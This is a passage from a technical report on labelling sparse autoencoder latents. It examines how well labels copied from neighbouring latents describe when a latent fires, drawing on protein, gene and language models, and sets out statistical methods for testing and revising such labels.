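|---|---|---|
| The latent's own Neuronpedia label | 100 | 43.3 |
| Nearest labelled neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained to describe latents | 76.2 | 45.1 |

The neighbour's label reached 78% of the correlation that the latent's own label did. That ratio is a little too high if an unrelated label would also score above zero, which the comparison didn't test. When only 1,024 latents per layer (0.8% of the total) had labels, neighbour labels fell to 56% of their full score, or about 19, and an unrelated label presumably scores no higher than that. On this assumption, the neighbour's label keeps between 61% and 78% of the advantage that the latent's own label has over an unrelated one.

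The drop to 19 also matters because someone who has labelled only a small part of a new dictionary is in much the same position, with the nearest labelled latent often far away.

Neighbour labels were closer in meaning to the latents' own labels than the untrained model's descriptions were, but they were worse at predicting activations. Taking the best of five attempts may have helped the untrained model, so the reversal in ranking isn't conclusive. It is still what we would expect if neighbours often share a topic but fire on different inputs.

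The test probably makes neighbour labels look better than they are. In Li, Guo and colleagues' formula, the "activation" is the dot product of the model's activation vector with $\mathbf{v}$, not the output of the latent's encoder. Two similar directions have similar dot products with most vectors, whether or not their latents fire together. In the earlier made-up topic with three split latents, each column has a dot product of 2.24 with its own latent's inputs and 1.79 with a sibling's inputs, where the latent doesn't fire. A sibling's label would therefore score fairly well on this measure even though its precision is zero. The measure would also miss absorption, because the activation vector for "short" can have a large component along the "starts with S" direction even when the latent for that feature doesn't fire.

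The choice of neighbours probably helped too. A footnote mentions a separate layer-by-layer version of the baseline, which implies that the main version searched all layers together. A latent's nearest neighbour could then be a copy of that latent in the next layer, which someone labelling a single dictionary would rarely have.

Similar latents in different layers can have very different labels. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) lists randomly chosen pairs from adjacent layers, including one with a Pearson correlation of 0.65 whose labels are "brands, names, and initials" and "names starting with 'Nik'". If the narrower latent fired on a subset of the broader one's inputs, and both fired at constant strength, that correlation would mean the subset was about 42% of the whole. Names starting with "Nik" can't be that large a share of all brands, names and initials, so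 either the broader latent fires much more strongly on those names or at least one label is wrong. GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, and the paper warns that they are often inaccurate, so the pair is weak evidence about firing conditions.

The labels in the Llama test have errors too, since the trained model's descriptions predicted activations slightly better than the Neuronpedia labels did. The averages also combine parents, siblings and duplicates. So we can't tell how much of the gap between 33.7 and 43.3 comes from splitting or absorption.

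### Three latents in one binding site

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) shows in much more detail how neighbours differ, using latents from a protein model. Simon and Zou studied the smallest version of ESM-2, a language model that treats amino acids as tokens. This version has six layers of 320 neurons, and they trained a dictionary of 10,240 latents for each layer. To find out what the latents represent, they compared each one's activations with Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators record protein features such as binding sites. The figures below are from the 2024 preprint, not the later version in *Nature Methods*.

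Simon and Zou grouped the latents by their decoder vectors, using UMAP, which places similar vectors close together on a plane, and HDBSCAN, which looks for dense clusters. They had rescaled every latent so that its highest activation was 1, which lengthens the decoder vectors of latents that fire strongly. UMAP then compared the vectors by Euclidean distance, so the clusters probably reflect how strongly the latents fire as well as the direction of their decoder vectors.

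One cluster contains latents for kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. Three of these latents fire on the protein's binding site, but not on the same amino acids. One fires on a helix and a sheet just before the catalytic loop, which carries out the reaction. The other two fire on different regions near the loop.

These latents agree much better if we compare whole proteins. Each one reaches an activation above 0.8 on the proteins that most activate the others, and Simon and Zou take this to suggest that all three recognise similar types of kinase. A neighbour label such as "kinase binding site" would therefore fit the protein but describe the position far too broadly. Copying the more exact label of one latent to another would give the wrong position. The result depends on the size of the unit in which we count co-activation, as it does with the 256-token blocks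 used to compare latents in Gemma.

Because the three kinase latents peak in the same proteins, a score may also fail to detect the mistake. Simon and Zou asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe 1,200 latents and then predict each latent's highest activation in new proteins. The median correlation with the measured values was 0.72, which is good evidence that the descriptions identify the right proteins. But one could probably swap the three kinase descriptions without lowering the score much.

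The link to kinases came from the latents' own activations, and no one assigned a neighbour label. The cluster showed only that the latents had similar decoder vectors. The pattern looks like feature splitting, but the preprint doesn't establish that cause because it doesn't compare the pattern with a smaller dictionary in which one latent covers the whole site.

### Beta barrels and a label that is too narrow

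Another cluster comes closer to being an example of a scored neighbour label. TonB-dependent receptors are proteins that carry nutrients across the outer membrane of some bacteria. Each receptor contains a beta barrel, a sheet of protein rolled into a tube, as do many other membrane proteins.

Three latents in the cluster carry the same Swiss-Prot label, "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel". Latent 1503 has an F1 score of 0.998 for this label, but the other two score 0.793 and 0.611 because they also fire on other barrels. Simon and Zou labelled each latent from its own activations, but labels copied from latent 1503 to its two neighbours would also have scored 0.793 and 0.611.

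Simon and Zou treat the latent as the classifier, so their precision is label coverage. They describe the two broader latents as having high recall. If that recall were exactly 1, the F1 scores would imply label coverages of 0.66 and 0.44, so about a third of one latent's firings and more than half of the other's would be outside TonB-dependent receptors. Coverage of all activations above zero might be even lower, because Simon and Zou tried five activation thresholds from 0 to 0.8 for each latent and label and kept the one with the highest F1.

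In the earlier examples, a narrow latent got a broad label and label coverage stayed high. Here the label is too narrow for two broad latents, and their own activating examples would reveal the mistake. A label for the whole cluster, such as "beta barrels", would suit the two broad latents better but would be too general for latent 1503.

The F1 scores don't fully describe firing conditions, because Simon and Zou count recall by domain instead of by amino acid. A domain is a distinct section of a protein, and it counts as detected if the latent fires anywhere in it. They explain the choice with latent 7653, which fires on two positions in tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. In the 45 test proteins of this family, the latent never fired outside the labelled domains, but its recall by amino acid was only 0.011 because each domain is hundreds of amino acids long.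 Counting by domain raises the recall to 1.0 and the F1 score from about 0.02 to 1.00.

The adjustment makes sense for Simon and Zou's purpose, which was to find out whether a latent is associated with a concept. But someone who reads "tyrosine recombinase domain" as a description of when latent 7653 fires would be wrong about 99% of the amino acids that fit the label. Similarly, the score of 0.998 means that latent 1503 fires somewhere in nearly every TonB-dependent receptor barrel and almost nowhere else, but it doesn't measure how much of the barrel activates the latent.

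The two general barrel latents still respond to TonB-dependent receptors even though latent 1503 specialises in them, so they don't show full absorption at the level of whole domains. The "starts with S" latent in Gemma, by contrast, doesn't fire on "short". The general barrel latents could still fail to fire on the amino acids that activate latent 1503, and recall by domain wouldn't reveal this. Simon and Zou didn't test for this or check whether the three latents came from one latent in a smaller dictionary.

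### A cluster that the database couldn't label

Swiss-Prot concepts cover fewer than 20% of the latents, so it would be tempting to label most of the rest from their neighbours. In one cluster, no latent had a Swiss-Prot label to copy. Simon and Zou identified it as a cluster for glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules.

Most of the evidence for that name comes from the latents' own activations. Simon and Zou show three of the latents responding to different positions in one glycosyltransferase, amsK. They also asked Claude to describe one latent from the proteins that activate it, and the description emphasised glycosyltransferases that use sugars attached to the carrier molecule UDP. (The preprint calls this latent 9046 in most places and 9047 in one figure heading.) For most of those proteins, the database mentions this function in text but has no annotated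 binding sites.

One protein did have annotated binding sites, and the latent fired on an amino acid next to each one. Simon and Zou used this pattern to propose binding sites in the other proteins, but they say these proposals still need to be validated.

This is reasonable evidence that the latents are related to glycosyltransferases, but much weaker evidence for using the cluster's name as each latent's label, because Simon and Zou don't report how often each latent fires on other proteins or what share of glycosyltransferases activates it. They named the cluster by inspecting the activations, so it isn't an example of successful neighbour labelling. They also didn't test whether splitting or absorption produced the cluster.

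### Guilt by association in Geneformer

Kendiukhov explicitly tested the idea behind neighbour labels. His atlas describes 82,525 latents from the 18 layers of Geneformer and 24,527 from the 12 layers of scGPT, another model of gene activity in single cells. To check whether the latents with no database match were noise, he counted how many shared a co-activation module with at least one annotated latent.

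He checked four layers of Geneformer, and the answer was 95–98.5%. But nearly all latents belong to a module anyway:

| Layer | Number of modules | All latents that belong to a module | Unannotated latents that share a module with annotated ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 99.3% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 12 | 97.7% | 95.3% |
| 11 | 8 | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| 17 | 7 | 97.7% | 96.2% |

Even in layer 5, which has the most modules, the average module contains about 370 latents. Since roughly half of all latents are annotated, a module this large would almost always contain an annotated one by chance. Shuffling the annotations at random would therefore make the last column about the same as the one before it. The actual figures are slightly lower in all four layers, so unannotated latents share modules with annotated ones a little less often than they would by chance.

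Kendiukhov's counts imply that 274 latents in these four layers belong to no module. Of these, 236 (86%) are unannotated, compared with 47% of latents overall. Some latents may fire too rarely to show significant co-activation or give a clear set of top genes, but the counts alone can't confirm this.

Kendiukhov acknowledges most of the problem. He writes that with so few modules, sharing one "may be nearly unavoidable", that latents may co-activate for purely statistical reasons, and that he did no perturbation experiment to validate the result. He concludes only that most unannotated latents aren't random noise.

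Module membership alone is not enough to support even that conclusion. Kendiukhov kept a link between two latents if their pointwise mutual information passed a significance threshold of 0.001. If this threshold applied to each pair separately, a latent that fired at random would have about five links by chance, because it has more than 4,500 possible partners. One link could be enough for the clustering algorithm to put it in a module. The average latent in layer 0 has about 194 links, so the number of links would be a better test for noise than module membership.

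Another of his tests was harder to pass, and its result was much less favourable. He clustered the unannotated latents by the overlap between their top 20 genes. Only 2–3% of them formed clusters of their own, including groups for ribosomal proteins and for assembling mitochondrial complexes.

Kendiukhov never gave an unannotated latent the label of its module or hid an annotation to test whether the module could predict it. Labels copied from the modules would have been very broad. The six modules in layer 0 correspond to the cell cycle and DNA replication, immune signalling, metabolism, translation, protein quality control, and the cytoskeleton and cell adhesion. At each position, 32 of the 4,608 latents are active, so the average latent fires on about 0.7% of positions. If each module's label described a sixth of all positions, its precision on an average latent could be no more than about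 4%.

In layer 0, latent 3717 responds to genes involved in cell division, such as CDK1 and CDC20, and latent 3607 responds to genes for copying and repairing DNA, such as MCM4 and RAD51. The label "cell cycle and DNA replication" would fit both but hide this difference, even though the top genes that Kendiukhov lists for them don't overlap.

Kendiukhov ran a different, stricter test on 50 of the annotated latents in layer 11, setting them to zero one at a time. The model's output typically changed 2.36 times as much for genes that fitted the latent's annotation as for other genes. He found no such difference in scGPT, although that experiment used the same placeholder value for every gene's activity instead of the real measurements. He ran no comparable test on the unannotated latents, so there is no evidence that a module's label would predict their effects.

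### Why modules and decoder neighbours disagree

In Geneformer, a search by decoder direction would usually find different neighbours. Kendiukhov compared the cosine similarity of latents in the same module with that of latents in different modules, and found a Cohen's $d$ (the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.075. If both sets of similarities are normally distributed with equal spread, a random pair from the same module has a higher cosine than a random pair from different modules about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

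An effect this small can still be highly statistically significant because a layer has more than 10 million pairs of latents. If the pairs were independent, a $d$ of 0.075 would be roughly 80 standard errors from zero. This helps explain how decoder similarity and co-activation can agree far beyond chance in Gemma even though neither predicts the other well for a particular latent.

The average might hide useful information about the closest pairs. Kendiukhov reports a mean absolute cosine of 0.033 to 0.040, depending on the layer, while random directions in Geneformer's 1,152 dimensions would average about 0.024. Some latents are therefore more closely aligned than random directions, and their labels might transfer better. He doesn't report labels or co-activation separately for the nearest pairs.

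The low value of $d$ also doesn't show that splitting or absorption has made decoder neighbours differ from co-activation neighbours, because two latents for different steps in a biological process can have unrelated directions and still be active together. Kendiukhov trained only one size of dictionary for each model, so he couldn't trace how latents split, and he didn't test for absorption.

### Families of paper topics

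Other groupings better support a shared label. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* studies embeddings (single vectors that each summarise a whole text) of about 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. Within a dictionary, it finds "feature families", in which a frequently firing parent latent appears alongside several children that fire less often. The paper suggests that the parent represents a broad concept that all the children share.

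If that interpretation is right, the parent's label would at least give the right topic for an undescribed child. Families are also easier to find in this set-up than in most language-model dictionaries, because an abstract can be about several topics at once. Siblings can therefore be active together, unlike latents for two different words.

The paper treats families separately from feature splitting, which it studies by matching latents between dictionaries of different sizes, so a family isn't evidence that its children split from the parent. The children also can't have fully absorbed the parent, because the method finds families from latents that fire together. If a parent had stopped firing on one child's abstracts, that child would have no link to it and could be missing from the family.

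For a sample family from computer science, the paper draws an arrow between two latents whenever their normalised co-occurrence is above 0.1. If co-occurrence here is the share of a child's abstracts on which the parent also fires, the weakest links could join a parent to a child that usually fires without it. The parent's label would then be doubtful even as a description of the topic.

GPT-4o labelled each latent separately instead of copying labels within the families. It used the five abstracts that activated the latent most and some that didn't activate it. A smaller model then used the label to predict whether the latent would fire on six new abstracts, three of which activated it. The median correlation between the smaller model's confidence and whether the latent fired was between 0.65 and 0.71 for computer science, and between 0.85 and 0.98 for astrophysics.

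These are good results for direct labels, but the same test could easily approve a neighbour label that is much too broad. Suppose a parent latent fires on 2% of abstracts and its child on 0.2%, always together with the parent. The parent's label then has a precision of only 0.10 on the child. But it fits all three test abstracts that activate the child, and there is a 95% chance that it fits none of the three random abstracts that don't, so a perfect predictor using the parent's label would usually classify all six correctly.

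### Latents that are easier to read as a group

Labels based on several latents can sometimes be more accurate than labels based on individual latents. In a post from a 2024 research programme, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for latents that fire together on the same token in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They measured co-occurrence with Jaccard similarity, using all the tokens on which each latent fires and not just its top examples. They removed the weakest links until no cluster had more than 200 latents.

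One cluster of latents in layer 12 of Gemma fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. A latent at its centre, called the hub, fires on every such phrase. Others, called spokes, distinguish between phrases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". Spokes can also fire together. On "many of", both the "some of" and "all of" latents are active, but the "some of" latent is stronger. On "almost all of", the "all of" latent is stronger.

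A direct label based only on the strongest examples of the "some of" latent could miss its weaker activations on "almost all of". Those activations are much easier to understand alongside a neighbouring latent, because the relative strengths of the two represent a range of amounts.

This differs from giving every latent in the cluster the same label. "Phrases about amounts with *of*" would suit the hub but be too broad for each spoke. Clarke and colleagues also found that the latents remained largely interpretable on their own. They didn't transfer labels between latents or score a shared label against activations.

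The hub keeps firing when the spokes do, so this cluster doesn't show full absorption. As with the feature families, the method selects for such cases because it links only latents that fire together. The clusters for days and months must also include latents that overlap, as in the study of concept manifolds, rather than only latents that each fire on a different word.

It isn't clear how typical the "of" cluster is. Clarke and colleagues searched Gemma clusters of five to seven latents for ones they could interpret, so they were likely to find clear examples. They found a similar cluster in layer 18 and another in a sparser dictionary for layer 12, with an average of 22 active latents per token instead of about 80. In the sparser dictionary, the categories were more distinct and the latents seemed to combine less.

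Co-occurrence became less common and clusters became smaller as the number of latents increased. Clarke and colleagues suggest that these clusters occur mainly in small dictionaries with coarse latents. If so, co-activation would help least with labelling in large dictionaries, which have the most latents to describe.

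## Checking a neighbour label against activations

A neighbour label can be useful even if it is often wrong, as long as someone tests it before relying on it. If the label is right, the latent should fire on inputs that fit it and not on others. Testing this requires two samples, because label precision and label coverage are proportions of different sets of inputs.

### Sampling inputs that fit the label

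The check goes as follows:

1. Turn the label into a rule that a person or a language model can apply without seeing the latent's activations. For "about San Francisco", the rule has to settle whether a passage about the 1906 earthquake counts.
2. Collect inputs that fit the rule, whether or not the latent fires on them.
3. Run the model on those inputs and count how often the latent fires. This share is an estimate of label precision.
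4. Collect a random sample of the latent's firings, from weak to strong, and count how many fit the rule. This share is an estimate of label coverage.

A list of activating examples, however long, can't replace step 2 because it includes only inputs that activate the latent. Someone who read every activation of latent 6510, the "starts with S" latent in Gemma, would not see "short", which starts with S but doesn't activate the latent.

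The strongest examples are a poor sample for step 4 too. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent whose top examples led to a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. A label based on the latent's whole range also mentioned "buff" and "Buffy". With this broader label, a language model told activating passages from others with 93% accuracy, compared with 74% with the label about buffers.

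For a label about spelling, a simple text search will find inputs for step 2. For a vaguer topic, a language model can search for suitable passages or write them. In a July 2024 post, the research group EleutherAI described asking a model to write ten examples for each of 300 labels from a GPT-2 dictionary. For a significant fraction of the labels, the examples didn't activate the latent. Either the model wrote poor examples or the labels left out necessary context. These labels came from the latents' own activations, so neighbour labels would presumably do worse.

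Examples written by a model can also make a label look better than it is. EleutherAI describes a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If a model asked to illustrate the label "the word *stop*" wrote only sentences containing "don't stop", the label would seem precise, even though the latent does not fire on "bus stop".

Some bad labels can be ruled out by counting alone. With $L$ for the inputs that fit the label and $A$ for those on which the latent fires, the two definitions give

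$$\text{label precision} = \text{label coverage}\times\frac{|A|}{|L|} .$$

Coverage is at most 1, so precision can't exceed $|A|/|L|$. For example, a latent that fires on 10 words can't have a precision above 0.10 for a label that fits 100. If the label fits the neighbour well, the neighbour's firing count is a reasonable estimate of $|L|$. A latent that fires a hundredth as often as the neighbour then has a precision of about 0.01 at best. This check requires no reading, but it doesn't help with absorption, where a general latent fires nearly as often as its label suggests.

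### How many inputs to test

Ten fitting inputs are usually enough to tell a precision of 0.2 from one of 0.8. Suppose we accept the label if the latent fires on at least six of the ten. A label with a true precision of 0.2 then has about a 0.6% chance of being accepted, and one with a true precision of 0.8 has about a 3% chance of being rejected. A narrow child that has inherited its parent's label will nearly always fail this test.

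Absorption is harder to find because the latent fires on most of the inputs that it should. If it misses a share $g$ of them, the chance that $n$ random inputs include at least one miss is $1-(1-g)^n$:

| Share of fitting inputs missed | Chance that 10 inputs include a miss | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |

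A quick check that catches narrow children will miss a 5% gap more often than not. A perfect score on ten inputs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a latent with a precision of only 0.74 has a 5% chance of achieving it.

The figures assume independent inputs, so it is better to take each one from a different document. For absorption, a sample of running text is more likely to include a common word like "short", but a list of distinct words covers more of the possible exceptions. Dalili and Mahdavi found absorption rates of around 20% in some GPT-2 dictionaries. At that rate, 14 distinct words would probably include a miss.

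A latent that rarely fires may not have ten firings to sample for the coverage check. But one can still collect or write inputs that fit its label, so the precision check works even for the latents with the least other evidence.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues use two automated scores to test labels on a large scale. Detection tests whether a label identifies the right kind of passage. A language model receives the label and several whole passages, and predicts which of them activate the latent. Fuzzing tests whether the label identifies the right tokens. The model receives passages with some tokens marked, and classifies the marked tokens as fitting the label or not.

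A label's fuzzing and detection scores can differ widely. For one latent in Gemma 2 9b, a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The scoring model could recognise the right verbs when they were marked, but the label was too vague about the contexts in which the latent fires on them.

Each test used 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 others. The median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while random labels scored 0.51 on both. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings of the labels, compared with 0.59 for detection scores.

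With Llama 70b as the scorer and 100 passages per latent, detection costs $588 per 100,000 latents, or $5,880 per million. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing a million labels directly at $200, nearly 30 times less. Even with only ten passages per latent, detection would cost about $590 per million, still more than writing the labels directly. Copying labels from neighbours therefore saves little money if someone then tests them properly. Copying makes more sense for latents with too few activations for a direct label.

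A good detection score also doesn't guarantee that a label is precise on ordinary text, because half the test passages activate the latent, while very few ordinary passages do. Suppose a latent fires in 0.1% of ordinary passages, and the scorer picks out 90% of the passages that activate it and 10% of those that don't. Detection accuracy is then 0.90, but in ordinary text only about 0.9% of the passages the scorer picks out would activate the latent. Some of those errors could come from the scorer rather than the label, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

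For that share to reach one half, the label could wrongly pick out at most about 0.09% of the non-activating passages. At that rate, fewer than one in ten random samples of 100 non-activating passages would contain such an error, so a sample of that size is far too small to measure the rate.

Simulation scores have a similar problem because researchers normally calculate them only on activating passages. EleutherAI points out that a simulator given the label "the word *stop*" could mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation.

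### Negatives from the neighbours

Non-activating passages, or negatives, test a label much more strictly if they activate similar latents. For example, if three latents divide a topic and the rarest one gets the topic's label, all 100 of its activating passages fit the label. If the topic appears in 1% of ordinary passages, about one of 100 random negatives also fits, so a perfect scorer gets an accuracy of 0.995. If the 100 negatives are instead passages on which one of the other two latents fires, they all fit the label and the accuracy drops to 0.50, no better than guessing.

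Fuzzing can sometimes catch a label that is too broad without a neighbour search, because the wrongly marked tokens come from activating passages. If the base64 latent for digits had the label "base64 text", many of the wrongly marked tokens would be letters in the same string. The scorer would accept them because they fit the label, and the label would lose points. But if the latent for "short" had the label "starts with S", most of the wrongly marked tokens would start with other letters, and the label would score well. EleutherAI found that its scorer was very bad at recognising wrongly marked passages, which makes fuzzing less useful for catching broad labels.

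The published pipelines mostly use random negatives:

| Work | Where the negatives come from | Use of similar latents |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Random passages for detection, random tokens for fuzzing | Tried decoder neighbours as a source of counterexamples |
| Paulo and colleagues | Passages that don't activate the latent | Proposed for future tests |

EleutherAI left its neighbour results in an appendix because the method did not fully account for latents that fire together. A passage that activates both the neighbour and the tested latent isn't a negative example, and one can filter it out by checking whether the tested latent activates anywhere in it. Paulo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels couldn't distinguish between very similar latents, so even direct labels often fail this test.

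A score based on negatives from neighbours depends on how close the neighbours are, so it isn't comparable between a small dictionary and a large one. It can show that a label is too broad, but it doesn't measure how often the label would be wrong in ordinary text. For a general latent with absorbed children, the useful negatives are passages containing words like "short", but the latents for those words may be too far away in the decoder for a neighbour search to find.

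Labelled text is another source of hard negatives. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched latents in Gemma 2 to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They analysed each site separately, so the posts without a given tag were still about the same broad subject. They counted a latent as active on a post if it fired on more than a certain share of the post's tokens, then calculated how well the latent predicted each tag.

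They suggest that a latent with high precision but low recall, or the reverse, probably represents a narrower or broader category than the tag. In this report's terms, a latent with high label coverage but low label precision probably represents a subcategory. We would expect this pattern when a child latent inherits its parent's label.

However, their combined score can hide this pattern. It is an F1 score adjusted as if every tag applied to one post in 1,000, which allows a fair comparison between common and rare tags. For a tag on 1% of posts, each untagged post that activates the latent counts about ten times. On a site with 10,000 posts, a latent that activates on only 10 of the 100 tagged posts and no others would score 0.18. A latent that activates on all 100 and 100 others would score 0.17, although its unadjusted F1 is 0.67. Anyone using the score to check labels should therefore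 look at precision and recall separately.

Jørgensen and Hansen ignore tags with fewer than 50 posts, and the lowest share of tokens they consider is 5%, so they never count a latent that fires on one word in a long post. For most sites, the whole experiment took less than 24 hours on one machine with H100 processors. But labelled text is useful only when the labels include the property being tested.

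### Rewriting a label that fails

A label that fails the check needs rewriting, and examples that don't activate the latent help here too. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe showing a language model 10 random phrases that activate a latent and 10 that don't, then asking what distinguishes the first group. They mostly reused existing labels for their dictionary of 65,536 latents. But when comparing the outputs of different models, they relabelled the 200 latents with the largest differences, in case some of the old labels were bad. This is a sensible way to save effort, because most latents never affect the result.

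Random negatives are unlikely to produce a narrower label. If the activating phrases are all about Mondays and the negatives are about cooking, football and tax, "days of the week" separates them perfectly. The labelling model has to mention Monday only when the negatives include other days, such as Tuesdays and Fridays. Someone revising a neighbour label should therefore take the negatives from phrases that activate the neighbouring latents the label came from.

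One way to check a label is to try to prove it wrong before accepting it. This means searching for inputs that fit the label but don't activate the latent, adding them to the negative examples, and asking for a new label, then repeating the process until the search finds no more. The final label then needs testing on inputs that weren't used to revise it, because a model can write a label that accounts for the known exceptions but no others. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) cites *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) as evidence that labels based on activating text are often superficial and oversimplified.

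A newer method, *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), labels latents without using activating text. It inserts a latent's decoder direction into a language model and trains the model's later layers to describe it. Meng, Guo and colleagues report that this works on latents not used in training and on separately trained dictionaries. Because the description depends only on the decoder direction, two latents with nearly parallel decoder columns would presumably get similar descriptions even if they never fired together. These labels therefore need the same check as neighbour labels.

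### Finding the cause of a failure

A failed check shows that the label is wrong but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. A latent produced by feature splitting needs a narrower label, while a general latent affected by absorption may only need a list of exceptions added to its label.

If two latents have similar decoder columns but never fire on the same token, this suggests splitting or absorption, because similar latents should often fire together. However, the absence of joint firings is informative only if we would have expected some in the sample. If two latents fire independently on shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ of $N$ tokens, the expected number of joint firings is $Np_ip_j$. This number must be at least 3 for the chance of seeing none to be below 5%. That takes 30,000 tokens for latents that each fire on 1% of tokens, but 7.5 billion for latents that each fire on 200 tokens in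 10 million.

Many unrelated latents also never activate together, and this is the main source of false alarms. For example, no token is both "short" and "Tuesday". To narrow down the cause, we can check whether the neighbour's label fits the inputs that activate the other latent. The label "starts with S" fits "short", so that latent's failure to activate on "short" looks like absorption. The label "starts with lower-case l" doesn't fit "LIFT", so that latent and the one that activates on "LIFT" look like pieces of a split. The test depends on the neighbour's label being right. If the base64 latent for letters were labelled "base64 text", its failure to activate on digits would also look like absorption.

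In a TopK dictionary, the general latent may also be inactive because $k$ other latents had larger pre-activations. Recomputing its activation without the limit of $k$ would show whether this happened.

Checking for a mismatch between encoder and decoder takes less compute because it needs only the weights. In the toy model of absorption, the parent's encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.71 instead of 1. No single threshold works for real dictionaries, however. Liu and Deng found an average cosine of about 0.8 across the layers of Gemma 2 9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and much lower values in Llama 3.1 8B. A latent with a cosine of 0.71 would be unremarkable in many layers, and the mismatch could come from ordinary interference between features.

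Comparing two latents might work better. In the idealised geometry of full absorption, the encoder cosine between parent and child is the same size as their decoder cosine but has the opposite sign. If the child's own content is eight times as strong as the parent's, the decoder cosine is 0.12 and the encoder cosine is −0.12. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, both are about six standard deviations from zero, so the pair would stand out even though neither latent is among the other's closest neighbours. But this is only a prediction from the toy model. If the child's encoder includes part of the parent's direction, as it did in one of the toy experiments, the encoder cosine rises towards zero or becomes positive.

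Ablation gives the strongest evidence that one latent has taken over another's role, and the absorption rate for first letters relies on it. Liu and Deng explain that ablation can support a claim about a latent's effect, because setting the latent's activation to zero removes what its decoder adds to the model's activations. It can't confirm a label's firing conditions, though, because it doesn't show which inputs make the latent fire.

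Removing almost anything has some effect, so Liu and Deng also used a control. They paired each latent whose decoder column promotes a coherent group of tokens with a latent that lacked such a group but fired at the same position and had a decoder column of nearly the same length. Removing a latent with a coherent group changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for its partner. They used the passage that activated each latent most, so the effects on typical passages may be smaller.

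Even with a control, ablation can falsely indicate absorption if the effect comes from the latent's other content, which is why Chanin and colleagues repeated their test on "short" with the first-letter direction removed. Ablation can also miss absorption if another latent supplies the same information or if the model has already copied that information to a later token. Exact ablation also takes a lot of computation. The Gemma dictionary that contains latent 6510 has 59 latents active per token, so testing one word takes about 60 runs of the model.

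### Breaking a decoder column into parts

The meta-SAE, the second autoencoder that Leask and colleagues trained on decoder columns, can also show what two neighbours have in common. It rebuilds each column from a few "meta-latents". It had 2,304 meta-latents for 49,152 columns and used an average of four per column.

The meta-latents that the two columns share help us judge a neighbour label. If the rugby latent and a neighbour share only the component for Ireland, "rugby" is a poor label for the neighbour. A meta-SAE could also show an absorbed role that activating examples wouldn't. The rugby and Einstein latents have first-letter components, as we would expect if they had absorbed a first-letter feature, but the components alone don't prove that a general first-letter latent fails to activate on those words.

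In a test of the descriptions, GPT-4o-mini was given the labels of a latent's components and asked to pick the latent's own label from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by chance. But the wrong options came from random latents. Two siblings could share most of their components, so the test doesn't show that a latent's components are enough to distinguish it from its siblings.

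False alarms and misses are both likely. The meta-SAE is a sparse autoencoder trained on fewer than 50,000 examples, so it can also have splitting and absorption. Its breakdowns are also incomplete. In a column like latent 1085's in Gemma, the first-letter part is so small that a meta-SAE could omit it with almost no increase in its reconstruction error.

Labelling meta-latents can also be circular. Leask and colleagues labelled each meta-latent from the labels and top examples of the latents that use it. If those labels had come from neighbours, the meta-latent's label could repeat their mistakes and appear to confirm them. Once the meta-SAE is trained, the labelling takes modest work because there are far fewer meta-latents than latents, but each dictionary needs a new meta-SAE.

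### Reading a label from the weights

Liu and Deng propose a way to describe latents without any text, while still using both the encoder and the decoder. They compare the encoder vector with the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, to find the tokens that should activate the latent. They also pass the decoder column through the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for each token, to find the tokens that the latent promotes:

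$$\text{input scores} = W_E\,\mathbf{w}_i, \qquad \text{output scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{d}_i).$$

Here each row of $W_E$ is a token's embedding, $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the output scores, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before multiplying by $W_U$.

The input scores are the most relevant to neighbour labels. A latent for upper-case L and one for lower-case L could have similar decoder columns, but their encoders should favour different tokens. Comparing the top tokens for each encoder would show this difference before anyone copied a label, and would take only a matrix multiplication.

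Liu and Deng call a latent "semantic" if its top tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. By the output scores, an average of 24% of latents per layer qualified in Gemma 2 2B, 26% in Gemma 2 9B and 21% in Llama 3.1 8B. By the input scores, only 9% qualified in Llama, nearly all of them in the first third of the model, where activations still resemble the embeddings. So for most latents, the weights alone don't provide a simple label.

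The percentages also depend on the thresholds, each of which Liu and Deng set at the median of one chosen layer. Moving all three from the 25th to the 75th percentile reduced the share for Gemma 2 9B from 50.5% to 10.0%, though the pattern across layers stayed much the same. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's classifications closely matched theirs, but they tested it only on latents that passed all three criteria or failed all three, not on the difficult cases that passed one or two.

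The judge saw only the top five tokens and decided whether they shared a meaning. It didn't test whether those tokens activate the latent. The input scores also leave out the encoder's bias and any activation threshold, so they can rank tokens but can't show where firing begins. They don't account for context either. A latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" could have "stop" at the top of its list, just like a latent that fires on every "stop".

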